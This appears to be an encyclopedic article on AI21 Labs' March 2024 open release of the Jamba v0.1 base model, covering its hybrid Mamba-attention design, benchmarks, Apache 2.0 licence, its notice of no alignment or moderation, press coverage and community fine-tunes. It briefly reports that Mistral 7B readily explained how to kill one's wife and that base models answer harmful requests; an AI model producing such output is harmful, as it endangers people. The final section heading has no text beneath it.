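# AI21 Labs' Jamba v0.1: an open release with a warning that the model was not aligned

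## The model and the paper AI21 published in March 2024

Jamba v0.1 is a large language model that the Israeli company AI21 Labs released on 28 March 2024. AI21 published the model's weights, the numbers a network learns in training, so that anyone could download and run it. The company attached a warning that the model had received no alignment training and had no moderation.

Amnon Shashua, Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen founded AI21 in 2017, and the company became known for its language models and writing software. According to CTech's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul*, in May 2026 it cut its staff from about 180 people to 70 and stopped selling standalone models to concentrate on Maestro, its system for optimising AI agents.

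AI21 released the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence. It also published *Model Card for Jamba*; a model card is a document that describes a model's uses, limits and test results. Lieber, Lenz and colleagues (2024) gave the technical account in *Jamba*, and AI21's launch post (2024) called the model "the world's first production-grade Mamba based model". Mamba is a kind of network layer that does part of the work attention does in other language models. The company wrote that nobody had scaled Mamba beyond 3 billion parameters before Jamba, which has 52 billion.

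### What a base model is

Developers make a base model by training a network only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge body of text, which for Jamba came from the web, books and code. Given some text, the resulting model produces a likely continuation. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of requests and good answers. Alignment, as AI21 uses the word here, means the further training that makes a base model follow instructions and behave acceptably in conversation.

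If someone types "Write a polite email declining a meeting," a tuned model writes the email. A base model may well continue with "Write a polite email accepting a meeting. Write a polite email asking for a refund," because on the web a sentence like that often appears in a list of exercises. The base model also responds to a harmful request by producing likely text, because nobody has trained it to refuse.

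The model card includes an example of Jamba's output. Given the words "In the recent Super Bowl LVIII," Jamba produced a short report on the Kansas City Chiefs' overtime win and then moved on to the halftime show, much as a newspaper article would.

Later results give some idea of how much further training can add. The Jamba Team's successor paper, *Jamba* (2025), describes Jamba-1.5-Mini, a model of the same size that AI21 tuned on conversations, particular skills and long documents. It scored 62.8 on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, compared with 29.3 for Jamba v0.1. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the score rose only from 67.4 to 69.7. These gains can't all be attributed to tuning, because AI21 also gave the newer model an extra phase of training on long documents. Still, the base model plausibly had most of the knowledge already and was much worse at applying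 it on request.

### How the architecture works

Most language models at the time were Transformers, whose central part is the attention layer. For every token, this layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, and the better the match, the more of that earlier token's value it mixes into its output. This gives the model direct access to any earlier point in the text. However, the computer has to keep the keys and values of the whole text in memory, in the key-value cache, and go through them again for each new token. This makes long documents slow and expensive to process.

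A Mamba layer, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton proposed in 2023, avoids the cache. It keeps a single summary of the text so far, called the state, and updates it with each token. In simplified form:

h(t) = A(t) · h(t−1) + B(t) · x(t)

Here x(t) is the current token's representation, h(t) is the state after that token, and A(t) and B(t) are coefficients that the layer computes from the token itself, so the update can keep some information and discard the rest. The state stays the same size no matter how many tokens the layer has processed. Older recurrent networks also had a fixed-size state, but engineers could not train them on many positions at once, and they handled distant connections badly. Mamba does better on both counts, but Lieber and colleagues acknowledge that Mamba models still trailed Transformers of comparable size. A fixed-size state has to lose some information,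 while an attention layer can go back to the original token.

Jamba uses both. Other groups had tried such hybrids. The largest that Lieber and colleagues mention is StripedHyena, which has 7 billion parameters and did less well than an attention-only model of the same size.

The third ingredient is the mixture of experts. Each layer normally has a small feed-forward network that processes every token after the attention or Mamba step. In every second layer, AI21 replaced that network with 16 parallel ones, called "experts", and a router that selects two of them for each token. All 16 must be kept in memory. Jamba therefore has 52 billion parameters in total but uses only 12 billion, its "active parameters", to process each token.

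The full model has four blocks with eight layers each. Every block has one attention layer and seven Mamba layers, for a total of four attention layers and 28 Mamba layers. Of these 32 layers, 16 contain experts.

Jamba works without the explicit signal for token order that transformers usually need, presumably because its Mamba layers already process tokens in sequence. When the researchers added a standard position signal to a small version, its average score on a common set of tests rose only from 39.6 to 40.1. Another problem appeared only at full size, when very large values inside the Mamba layers made the training error jump. The researchers fixed this by adding a normalisation step that rescales those values.

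### Memory, and who could run the model

The size of the cache is the number of tokens times the number of attention layers times the bytes each layer stores per token. AI21 mainly compared Jamba with Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral with 46.7 billion parameters, 12.9 billion of them active. Mixtral has attention in all 32 of its layers and needs 32GB of cache for a text of 256K tokens, or about 4 kilobytes per token per layer. Jamba stores the same amount per token in each attention layer but has only four such layers, so its cache for the same text is 4GB, an eighth of the size.

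The weights need far more room than that. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, 52 billion parameters take about 52GB, which fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80GB of memory and leaves space for the text. At 16 bits they take about 104GB and do not fit. AI21 published the weights at 16 bits, so a user with one such GPU had to compress them first. AI21 recommended leaving the Mamba parts uncompressed to protect quality, so the actual total is somewhat above 52GB.

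With that done, one GPU could handle texts of up to 140K tokens. By AI21's measurements, this was twice the length Mixtral could handle on the same hardware and seven times the length Meta's Llama-2 70B could. The full 256K tokens that AI21 advertised required more than one GPU.

An 80GB GPU is data-centre equipment that few home computers have, but a university group or a small company could own one, and others could rent one. Fine-tuning the model was not much harder than running it. AI21's example, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged, needs about 120GB of GPU memory, or two such GPUs. The group able to run or fine-tune this unaligned model was therefore much larger than the handful of companies able to train one from scratch.

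### How well it performed

Lieber and colleagues introduce their benchmark results with some reserve, writing that such tests "correlate only partially with what matters in real applications". Their main figures are these:

| Test | What it contains | Jamba | Mixtral | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 67.4 | 70.6 | 69.8 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 59.9 | 60.4 | 55.3 |
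| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 87.1 | 86.7 | 85.3 |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 45.4 | 50.3 | 51.2 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 29.3 | 34.8 | 29.9 |

In its launch post, AI21 wrote that Jamba "outperforms or matches" the best models of its size on a wide range of benchmarks. That is fair for HellaSwag and GSM8K but overstated for reasoning and programming, where Jamba was about five points behind Mixtral.

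The hybrid design improved quality only slightly on long documents, where one would expect it to help. On five sets of questions about long texts, Jamba beat Mixtral on three (finance, stories and Wikipedia) and lost on two (legal contracts and science fiction), never by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also claim a better average, but the published, rounded scores average 0.436 for Jamba and 0.434 for Mixtral, which is practically a tie. Jamba did well at finding a single sentence planted in texts of up to 256K tokens, which is notable for a model with only four attention layers.

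Jamba's main advantage was speed. With a 128K-token text on four GPUs, it generated output three times as fast as Mixtral, though the two ran at about the same speed on short texts. Jamba achieved this without the years of software optimisation that engineers had put into Transformers. The results suggest that AI21 had built a model that roughly matched a good Transformer and handled long inputs much more efficiently, not a more capable one. Newer models passed all of these scores long ago.

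### Why AI21 mixed the two kinds of layer

The paper's more lasting contribution is probably its ablations, experiments that compare versions of a model differing in one design choice. Lieber and colleagues trained an attention-only model, a Mamba-only model and hybrids of the two, each with 1.3 billion parameters and on 250 billion tokens. Their average scores on general tests were close, at 36.4 for attention, 36.1 for Mamba and 37.2 for the hybrids. Hybrids with one attention layer in eight did as well as those with one in four, so AI21 chose one in eight, which needs less compute.

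Three tasks did not fit the pattern, most clearly IMDB, in which the model labels film reviews as positive or negative after seeing a few labelled examples. The attention model scored 84.1 and the hybrid 90.9, but pure Mamba scored 48.8, about the same as guessing.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that pure Mamba had often replied "Very Good", "Funny" or "3/10" where the examples called for "Positive" or "Negative". Many of these replies were reasonable judgements of the review in the wrong format, so the score understates how well the model had processed the text. It had failed to pick up the form of the task from the examples, an ability called in-context learning.

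Lieber and colleagues base their explanation on earlier work that tied in-context learning in Transformers to induction heads. These are parts of attention layers that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and copy what came after it. A pure Mamba model has no attention layers, so it cannot have such heads. In the small hybrid model, Lieber and colleagues found 12 of them across all three attention layers. They present the explanation as a conjecture and call the one head they illustrate anecdotal evidence. The results on the other two tasks fit the explanation. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, pure Mamba scored 27.7, the hybrid 43.7 and the pure attention model 45.8, and the ordering was the same on QuAC.

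The result matters especially for a base model, because putting examples in the prompt is one of the main ways to get a model without instruction tuning to do a particular job. A base model that cannot follow the examples is of little use until somebody tunes it.

### The reason for the open release, and the missing checkpoints

Lieber and colleagues call the open licence "somewhat unusual for a new architecture" and explain that the design "calls for further study, experimentation, and optimization by the community". AI21's launch post also invites this work. AI21 stood to gain from it too, since the researchers expected Jamba's speed advantage to grow once outside engineers optimised software for it. Neither purpose required an aligned model. People can study an architecture using a base model, and AI21 was meanwhile preparing an aligned version, Jamba-Instruct, for its own platform.

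Lieber and colleagues said repeatedly that they planned to release checkpoints, or saved weights, from their ablation runs, which went up to 7 billion parameters. For research, these smaller models would have been at least as useful as the large one. Anyone with both the pure Mamba model and the hybrid could have tested the induction-head explanation directly.

AI21 appears never to have released the models from the paper's ablation experiments. Its releases are on Hugging Face, where its page showed a total of 17 models at the end of April 2026. The models listed there by name are all later products, and the company's five collections cover Jamba 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, Reasoning 3B and Jamba2. AI21 did publish some very small Jamba models, but they do not match the experiments. *Jamba-tiny-dev*, which AI21 offers for debugging and software tests, has 319 million parameters and was trained on about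 40 billion tokens. The smallest ablation models in the paper had four times as many parameters and were trained on six times as many tokens.

The 2025 successor paper repeats the main lessons of the ablations, but its main text no longer mentions a plan to release the checkpoints. A late release now looks unlikely. Globes' *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* reported in May 2026 that AI21 had struggled to sell its language models. The staff who stayed were to keep improving those models' algorithms as well as developing Maestro, but there are far fewer of them.

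## The licence and the warning, as worded in each document

AI21 warned people about the model in the paper, the model card and the launch post. The warnings overlap, but the strictest sentence appears only in the paper.

Lieber and colleagues put their warning at the end of the paper's introduction, under the bold heading "Important notice". They write that the released model did not go through alignment or instruction tuning and has no moderation mechanisms, meaning filters or trained refusals that block harmful inputs or outputs. They add that the model "should not be used in production environments or with end users without additional adaptation". A production environment is the live system that customers use.

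The card has a "Notice" section near the bottom, after the benchmark scores. There AI21 writes that Jamba "did not undergo any alignment for instruct/chat interactions" and lacks "safety moderation mechanisms". The company describes the model as a foundation for fine-tuning and custom solutions, and adds that "guardrails should be added for responsible and safe use". Guardrails are safety measures that a developer adds to or around a model before people use it.

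In the launch post, AI21 kept the advice about using the model as a foundation and adding guardrails almost word for word, but dropped the rest of the warning. Readers could infer that the model was unaligned only from the next lines, which invite them to join a waiting list for "the aligned version of Jamba".

| Point | Paper | Card | Launch post |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment training | Stated | Stated, for instruct and chat use | Implied |
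| No moderation | Stated | Stated | Absent |
| Add guardrails | Absent | Stated | Stated |
| Keep out of production and away from end users unless adapted | Stated | Absent | Absent |

The last row matters most. A developer who read the whole Hugging Face card would learn that Jamba had no moderation, but the warning against putting it in front of customers appeared only in the paper.

The paper's version has its own weakness, because Lieber and colleagues don't explain what "additional adaptation" means. The card's fine-tuning example, which trains Jamba on English quotations, would literally adapt the model without making it any safer. The researchers presumably meant alignment and moderation, since they had just listed both as missing.

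### How the warnings changed over time

The model's Hugging Face repository, AI21's *Jamba-v0.1*, began on 28 March 2024 with a 28-byte card. That is too short to contain a warning but exactly the length of the three-line header that declares an Apache 2.0 licence, so the licence was probably there before the warning. AI21 then updated the card seven times by 1 April, including four times on launch day. All seven changes are labelled "Update README.md", so it is unclear which one added the warning. The warning was in place by June 2024.

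Lieber and colleagues revised their paper in July 2024. Their notice seems to date from the first version, because it also appears in a copy of the paper that has fewer references than the revised one.

By May 2026 AI21 had added a pointer at the top of the card to "a better, instruct-tuned version", Jamba-1.5-Mini, and to the larger Jamba-1.5-Large. It had also rewritten the fine-tuning example, but it had left the notice at the bottom unchanged. The card still ended with a line promising that the Instruct version of Jamba was "coming soon", although AI21 had long since updated the launch post to announce that this version was live. The pointer is probably the most useful safety change AI21 made to the page, because it steers newcomers towards a tuned model, but in the pointer AI21 recommends the newer models for their quality and doesn't mention safety.

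### What Apache 2.0 permits

AI21 released Jamba v0.1 under a standard licence, the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004), rather than writing its own.

Under section 2, anyone may copy, modify, sublicense and distribute the work, free of charge and anywhere in the world. The grant is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". Section 3 adds a licence to any of the licensor's patents that the work would otherwise infringe. Users lose those patent rights if they sue someone claiming that the work infringes a patent. The licence has no other termination clause.

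The conditions in section 4 apply only to people who pass the work on. They must include a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices. Nothing in the licence restricts what a user does with the work. A company could sell access to Jamba or build a public chatbot on it without asking or telling AI21.

Section 7 of the licence offers the work "as is", without warranties, and makes users "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work". Section 8 excludes liability for damages, even if the licensor had been told that damage was possible. It makes an exception where the law requires one, such as for deliberate and grossly negligent acts.

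### Whether the warning binds anyone

A company that connected the untuned Jamba v0.1 to a public help page in April 2024, with no filter, would have done what Lieber and colleagues advised against. It would still have complied with the licence, and AI21 could not have withdrawn its permission.

The notice is therefore advice. Klyman (2024) makes the same distinction for the whole industry in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*. Model cards "are not enforceable contracts", Klyman writes, and licences seldom refer to them, so a card that calls a use out of scope does not have the force of a binding policy that prohibits it.

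The model card's "Notice" heading could mislead someone who knows the licence. Apache 2.0 requires redistributors to pass on the attribution notices in a file named NOTICE, but AI21's "Notice" is a section of the model card. Moving the text into a NOTICE file would have changed little, because under the licence the contents of such a file "are for informational purposes only and do not modify the License". The duty to pass notices on also covers only attribution and similar notices. A safety warning doesn't obviously qualify, so someone could fine-tune Jamba and publish the result without the warning.

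When Jamba was released, AI21 had binding rules for its hosted models that did not apply to people running the unaligned Jamba model themselves. According to Klyman's list of policies, last updated three weeks after the release, AI21's usage guidelines banned misinformation and barred customers from automatically posting output from AI21 Studio, its paid platform, anywhere that more than 100 people might see it.

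AI21 can reasonably argue that the licence and the warning are consistent because they cover different things. The licence sets out what people may do with the model, and the warning describes what it is fit for. Section 7 of Apache 2.0 leaves users to judge whether the model is appropriate for their use, and the warning gives them a fact they need to make that judgement.

If AI21 had banned some uses in the licence, it would have had to give up the open-source label because, as Klyman points out, open-source software by definition cannot restrict use. The ban would also have been hard to enforce. Developers can't see what people do with a model on their own machines, and it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, which puts in doubt any licence that depends on copyright.

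The reply seems partly right, since AI21 could give everyone permission and also tell them to be careful without contradicting itself. But if a warning is the only safeguard, its effect depends heavily on who reads it, and AI21 left its clearest sentence out of the two documents that most developers would see first. Binding rules may also have an effect even when nobody enforces them because, as Klyman argues, companies that take a licence will probably comply to avoid legal risk. The company with the help page would have faced no such risk for ignoring the warning. At most, if its chatbot had harmed someone, the notice might have been used as evidence that the company should have known better.

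### "Production-grade" but not for production

AI21's marketing makes the missing sentence harder to excuse. The launch post repeatedly calls Jamba "production-grade", starting in the subtitle. Lieber and colleagues also call it "the first production-grade Attention-SSM hybrid model" (SSM stands for state-space model, the family that includes Mamba), yet they end the same introduction by telling readers not to use it in production.

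In the launch post, AI21 also announced that Jamba would join the chipmaker NVIDIA's catalogue of models for developers as a "NIM inference microservice", a package that runs a model as a ready-made service. AI21 (2024) had explained earlier that month that developers could try its models through NVIDIA's servers, then download the package and deploy it with NVIDIA's business software.

On a charitable reading, none of this conflicts with the notice, because "production-grade" describes the model's size and quality, which it can have before anyone adds guardrails. Earlier Mamba models were small research prototypes, while Jamba was as large as the models companies used. The launch post's phrase "production-grade scale and quality" supports this reading, and in the card AI21 uses the more careful "production-scale". The NVIDIA plan is also consistent with the notice, provided that the business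 developers add the guardrails themselves.

The other reading takes "production-grade" in its normal sense, which to a software developer is ready for live use. Someone who read only the launch post would have learned that Jamba was production-grade, that NVIDIA would package it for business applications, and that guardrails "should be added", which sounds like routine good practice. They would not have learned that the model had no moderation at all, or that its makers advised against using it with customers as it stood.

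The researchers most likely meant the first reading, since they could hardly have overlooked a contradiction within one introduction. The launch post is harder to defend because it was aimed at business developers, the people most likely to take "production-grade" in its usual sense, and one sentence from the paper would have corrected that misreading.

It is unclear whether NVIDIA ever listed v0.1. In April 2026 the only AI21 model in NVIDIA's catalogue was jamba-1.5-mini-instruct, which had received the tuning that v0.1 lacked.

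### What AI21 left out

None of the three documents reports a test for toxic output, social bias or misuse. AI21 advised developers to add guardrails but did not name any particular harm that the model might cause or list any prohibited uses.

Lieber and colleagues describe the training data in two sentences. Besides naming the kinds of text, they say only that the dataset was in-house, that AI21 last updated it in March 2024, and that the company filtered it for quality and removed duplicates. They don't give its size or mix of languages, or say whether anyone removed personal information or harmful material.

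Safety tests are of limited use for a base model, which has no refusals to test and which somebody else will retrain. A score for the raw model would not have predicted how a tuned version behaved. But developers can make a model safer before any tuning by filtering its training data, and Klyman notes that they frequently do. OpenAI, for example, reported reducing the amount of inappropriate erotic text in GPT-4's training data. If AI21 did something similar, it could have said so in a sentence. A simple measurement, such as how often the model continues a neutral passage with abuse, would also have helped the developers whom AI21 was asking to add guardrails.

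The nearest thing to a safety measure in the documents is Jamba's score of 46.4 on TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans designed to measure how far models repeat common misconceptions. Jamba did about as well as Mixtral, which scored 46.8, and Llama-2 70B, which scored 44.9. Lieber and colleagues list the test among their general benchmarks and make no safety claim for it. That is fair, because the test doesn't measure whether a model will help someone do harm, and a truthful model could do more harm if it gave accurate instructions for making a poison.

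### How other developers worded theirs

Warnings like AI21's were already common. Klyman quotes several from models that had no binding use policy. EleutherAI, a research group, described its GPT-NeoX-20B as "not intended for deployment as-is". The model card for MPT-30B, from the software company Databricks, told developers not to use it "for human-facing interactions without further guardrails and user consent". Both models, like Jamba, had Apache 2.0 licences. The MPT-30B warning is closer to AI21's because it combines the two parts that AI21 split between its paper and its model card.

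AI21 seems to have drawn on Mistral's model cards for the wording of its own. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* also ends with a section called "Notice", whose single sentence describes the model as "a pretrained base model" that "therefore does not have any moderation mechanisms". Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-8x7B*, the card for Mixtral, repeats the sentence with the name changed. Mistral released both models under Apache 2.0. AI21 compared Jamba mainly with Mixtral, so its staff had very likely seen that card. They improved on it by mentioning alignment, describing the intended use and recommending guardrails.

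Mistral released Mistral 7B in 2023 as a download link, with no mention of safety. The safety researcher Paul Röttger then published a list of 178 questions and answers, and 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* reported that the model would readily explain how to kill one's wife. Mistral did not state that the model had no moderation until after the release. Röttger told the site that if Mistral had meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have been "explicit about that from the get go". He also objected that Mistral had either run no safety evaluations or not published them. AI21 was more explicit from the start, since it appears to have published the paper's notice with the model, but it too either ran no safety evaluations or did not publish them.

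Elon Musk's xAI gave less warning than either. *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), published eleven days before Jamba, describes a "raw base model checkpoint", released under Apache 2.0 and not fine-tuned "for any specific application, such as dialogue". The post does not mention moderation, guardrails or safety. The Vector Institute's *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* explained that the weights had received no alignment training, so people should not expect Grok-1 to do well in chat. Grok-1 has 314 billion parameters and needs eight 80GB GPUs, which meant far fewer people could run it than Jamba.

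Databricks released DBRX a day before Jamba, under different terms. Its earlier MPT-30B had come with a permissive licence and a warning, but Databricks (2024) wrote its own licence for DBRX. Anyone who uses the model agrees to an acceptable use policy. If a user breaks the terms, Databricks may end the licence, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. Anyone who passes the model on must include the agreement, so the rules are meant to stay with the weights, which was not true of AI21's notice. The licence is also stricter in ways that have little to do with safety. For example, it forbids using DBRX's output to improve other language models, and it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission.

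Databricks' card, *DBRX Base*, is also more informative than Jamba's. Databricks warns that output may be "inaccurate, incomplete, biased, or offensive", advises further safety testing for each application, and gives the size of the training set (12 trillion tokens) and its main language (English). People had to log in and share their contact details to download the weights. But Klyman's doubts about enforcement apply here too, and the card describes only evaluations of ability.

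Databricks was less frank than AI21 about moderation. Its card makes clear that DBRX Base has had no instruction tuning or chat training, but doesn't mention that it lacks moderation. The card even recommends the base model "as an off-the-shelf model for text completion", whereas Lieber and colleagues told Jamba's users to adapt the model first.

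## How the press, users and developers received the release

Journalists covered Jamba mainly as a new kind of architecture. Of four news articles about the launch, two mentioned near the end that the model lacked safeguards, and two did not mention it.

### The launch coverage

SiliconANGLE's *AI21 Labs’ Jamba infuses Mamba to bring more context to transformer-based LLMs* (2024) appeared on launch day and dealt mostly with context length and memory. Near the end, the site reported that the Apache 2.0 license puts few restrictions on commercial use, but that AI21 had warned that Jamba was not yet ready for commercial use. The model had no safeguards against toxic output or bias, so its answers might be offensive, inappropriate or inaccurate.

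SiliconANGLE's warning about toxicity and bias was more useful to an ordinary reader than AI21's own wording, because none of the company's three documents mentions either. Either AI21 told journalists more than it published, or the reporter worked out what a lack of moderation would mean in practice. SiliconANGLE also slightly changed the advice from Lieber and colleagues, who had warned against using the model in production without further adaptation. Their wording leaves a business free to adapt the model and sell the result.

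In *AI21 Labs Unveils Jamba*, an article for the news site Maginative, McKay called the model "production-grade" in the headline and "a research model without the necessary safeguards for commercial use" in the closing paragraph. McKay also wrote that business developers would be able to deploy Jamba through NVIDIA. The article has a note at the foot that the paper "is now available", so McKay probably wrote the piece before the paper came out and learned of the missing safeguards elsewhere.

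The two articles probably share a source. Both equate 256K tokens with about 210 pages, and both give Meta's Llama 2 a context window of 32,000 tokens, about eight times its real size.

VoiceBot's *AI21 Debuts Hybrid Structure Generative AI Model Jamba* includes no warning and quotes Or Dagan, AI21's vice president of product, as saying that Jamba would let businesses "deploy critical use cases in production at record speed". Dagan may have meant the architecture, or the model after someone had adapted it, but a reader of the article would have come away with roughly the opposite of the paper's advice.

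VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs juices up gen AI transformers with Jamba* also omitted the warning. It did report that these were "early days", that Jamba was not yet part of AI21's enterprise offering and that an instruct version was coming, so readers could tell that the product was unfinished but not that it was unmoderated. *Unveiling Jamba* (2024), on the trade site insideHPC, reads like AI21's own publicity, and its subtitle begins with "production-grade".

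The omissions are easy to understand. The architecture was the news, and AI21's launch post did not mention moderation either.

### What users talked about

On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, people mostly wanted to know whether they could run Jamba and whether its long context was any good. One commenter had tried to load it on consumer graphics cards and got stuck at 71%. Another asked about using two RTX 3090s, gaming cards with 24GB of memory each. Someone replied that a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter would fit easily and should produce more than 60 tokens a second.

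The arithmetic supports the first half of that reply, since 52 billion parameters at 4 bits take about 26GB and the two cards hold 48GB, but the speed was a guess. Another commenter noted that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on home computers, would need new code to handle Jamba's mix of layers. Still, 4-bit compression made it possible for keen hobbyists to run the model too.

Several people were sceptical about long context in general. They complained that developers test it by asking a model to find a planted fact, which is much easier than doing something complicated with a long text. One wanted to see Jamba's accuracy on long inputs as well as its speed. Another was disappointed that Jamba had a context limit at all, because they thought Mamba's appeal was that it had no limit.

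Nobody in the thread mentioned the warning. One commenter quoted a sentence from McKay's article word for word, so at least one participant had probably seen a page that carried it. Another welcomed "a full production level model using Mamba", which suggests that AI21's marketing phrase had spread more widely than its warning. Commenters did discuss the licence, and they liked its lack of binding rules. One praised Apache 2.0 as more generous, and another complained about models, such as Llama 2, whose licences enforce an acceptable use policy.

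The Hugging Face user ReXommendation welcomed the lack of moderation in a thread titled *I'm glad the model comes uncucked and uncensored, thank you*. The post quoted the model card's sentence about missing moderation and the need for guardrails, and added "that's what I've been waiting for". The thread survives in a copy on a mirror site. The account "ordagan" closed it with no visible reply. The same account edited AI21's model card on 1 April 2024 and presumably belongs to Or Dagan. Closed threads on Hugging Face remain readable, so this may have been routine tidying.

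The warning ReXommendation quoted was probably on the card within five days of the release. Hugging Face numbers discussions and proposed code changes in a single sequence. This thread is number 20, and AI21 had accepted number 24 by 1 April, so ReXommendation must have opened the thread by then.

One comment doesn't show what users in general thought, and there are harmless reasons to want an unmoderated model, such as a novelist's frustration with refusals. ReXommendation was also getting a base model, which is less convenient than an uncensored chatbot. But the comment points to a problem with relying on a notice. A sentence that deters a cautious business can also attract someone who wants a model without limits, and AI21 had no way to address only the business.

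### What developers built

On launch day, a developer with the username winglian proposed a fix so that people could fine-tune Jamba with QLoRA, according to the commit history in AI21's repository. Like AI21's own fine-tuning example, QLoRA trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, but it saves memory by compressing the original weights to 4 bits.

The developer mlabonne was uploading a chat model called Jambatypus by 2 April. The model card, *Jambatypus-v0.1*, gives the full training recipe. Training took 168 steps on two 80GB GPUs and made one pass through Open-Platypus-Chat, a public set of instructions and answers. At the listed batch size and text length, that is at most 11 million tokens. The error on held-out examples fell from 1.03 to 0.96.

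The card includes nothing from AI21's notice and adds no guardrails. It also provides code for a chat page with the default instruction "Perform the task to the best of your ability". The last line of that code turns on a setting that creates a temporary public web address. Anyone who ran the code as written would have put a model derived from Jamba on the open internet without a filter. They could also have claimed to follow the paper's advice, because mlabonne had adapted the model.

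Jambalpaca, by the same developer, was hardly more than a trial run. mlabonne's *Jambalpaca-v0.1* records results only up to the fourth training step, although the settings called for ten steps just to bring the learning rate up to its planned level. The card's "Intended uses & limitations" section contains only the placeholder "More information needed".

A third developer, Severian, made Jamba-Hercules, which is in a Hugging Face collection called *Jamba Models*. Its card has sample code and a sample answer but no notice and no guardrails. In the sample, the user asks how a tree could leave the earth and become "astro-biological". The model replies with several fluent paragraphs about assessing the tree's fitness for space travel, training it to tolerate low gravity and having staff look after it in orbit. The model had clearly learned to answer like an assistant, but it did not question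 the silly premise, and nothing on the card indicates that Severian trained it to decline dangerous requests.

Instruction tuning alone can make an unaligned model easier to misuse, because a user can simply ask for harmful instructions instead of having to write a text that a base model would naturally continue with them. The models may have picked up a few refusals from the new training data, but none of the three model cards includes a test of this.

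Apache 2.0 did not require these developers to repeat a safety warning, and each named Jamba v0.1 as the base model, so readers could find AI21's model card. The fine-tunes were also small hobby projects. In 2025 a Hugging Face list, *Jamba FTs*, showed between 15 and 20 downloads for each.

Documentation was generally thin. An earlier copy of the same list has seven fine-tunes, and its compiler was often guessing at how they were made. One entry reads "some mysterious MoE merge (???)". The compiler thought Jambalpaca's training data was possibly alpaca-gpt4, but mlabonne's settings list a different dataset. If an interested reader could not tell what data a model was trained on, a warning attached to the original was unlikely to be passed on through several rounds of modification.

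### Why AI21 cannot take the model back

A separate Hugging Face account, ChipHolmes, hosts a copy of the model called *Jamba-v0.1-archive*, and Hugging Face counted 176 downloads of it in a month in mid-2026. If AI21 deleted its own repository, other people would still have the weights. The licence is irrevocable, so AI21 could not have the copy removed just because it changed its mind.

Some fine-tunes would keep the model available too. The Jambatypus repository contains both an adapter and a merged model, in which mlabonne combined the adapter with all 52 billion of Jamba's parameters. Anyone who downloaded the merged model has a complete, slightly altered Jamba. Jambalpaca is only an adapter and doesn't work without the original weights. There is no register of the copies on private machines.

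ChipHolmes kept AI21's card in its archive, including the warning, which the fine-tunes left out. The card also has the pointer to Jamba 1.5, so ChipHolmes must have copied it after AI21 added that. If AI21 later found a serious fault in v0.1 and rewrote its warning, the archive would still show the old one until ChipHolmes changed it. The documentation for PaddleNLP, a toolkit for language models, also reprints AI21's card on a site that AI21 doesn't run.

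Because the release is permanent, other researchers can still check published results on Jamba v0.1, whatever happens to AI21. But a developer who wants safety work done on an open model has to do it before release or rely on others to choose to do it afterwards.

### How widely people used it

Hugging Face shows how many times people downloaded a model in the past month and how many accounts have "liked" it. Stored copies of its pages give these figures for Jamba v0.1:

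| Date | Downloads in the past month | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| About June 2024 | 26,800 | 1,140 |
| August 2024 | Not available | 1,160 |
| 2025 | 5,930 | 1,180 |
| May 2026 | 3,214 | Not available |

The first row's date is an estimate based on the number of likes, because the page it comes from is undated. Nearly all the likes arrived in the first few months. Discussion also slowed. Users had opened at least 24 discussion threads and change proposals by 1 April 2024, but the page's counter rose only from 47 to 50 between August 2024 and February 2025.

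Downloads of Jamba v0.1 fell by almost 90% over two years to 3,214 a month, which is still a lot for an obsolete model. Of ten later AI21 models on Hugging Face in April 2026, only Jamba-Mini-1.5 had more, with about 13,700. The newer Jamba2-Mini had about 1,560. The v0.1 card directs readers to Jamba-Mini-1.5, which may have added to that model's downloads, but the figures don't record how people found it.

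The 3,214 downloads of AI21's model in May 2026 could represent a few dozen users or a few thousand. One automated test that downloads the model every night adds 30 a month, while a company that downloaded it once in 2024 and still runs it adds none.

### Outside tests and criticism

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran the same tests on thousands of open models, measured Jamba v0.1's capabilities but not its safety. The metadata of AI21's model card includes the results. Jamba scored 16.45 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and 3.71 on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries. The leaderboard set zero at the score a model would get by guessing, so the MuSR result is barely better than chance.

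Other outside scrutiny of AI21 focused on different models. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), a transparency report on the company, came out in May 2024, two months after the Jamba release, but it covered Jurassic-2, an older model that AI21 offered only as a hosted service. AI21 disclosed for that report that it had trained Jurassic-2 on 1.2 trillion tokens, so it might well have answered a similar request about Jamba v0.1, for which it never published a figure. The safety company Enkrypt AI later worked with AI21 on an aligned model, but they started from Jamba 1.5, according to AI21 Labs' *Jamba 1.5a*.

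Searches found no independent safety test of v0.1, no criticism of the release by a safety researcher and no documented case of misuse. Any of these may still exist. Misuse would be hard to trace because someone who generates spam or abuse on their own computer has no reason to name the model, and it would be harder still to trace if they used a fine-tune under a new name.

There are also innocent explanations for the silence. AI21 had disclosed the lack of moderation, so it avoided one of the complaints about Mistral 7B. Jamba also added little to what a malicious user could already do, because Mixtral, a comparable base model, had been available for months. Jamba's efficiency with long documents is some help for searching stolen files but not much for finding dangerous knowledge. By 2026 far more capable open models were available to download, so a malicious user would have little reason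 to choose Jamba v0.1.

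## How AI21 handled safety and licensing in later Jamba models

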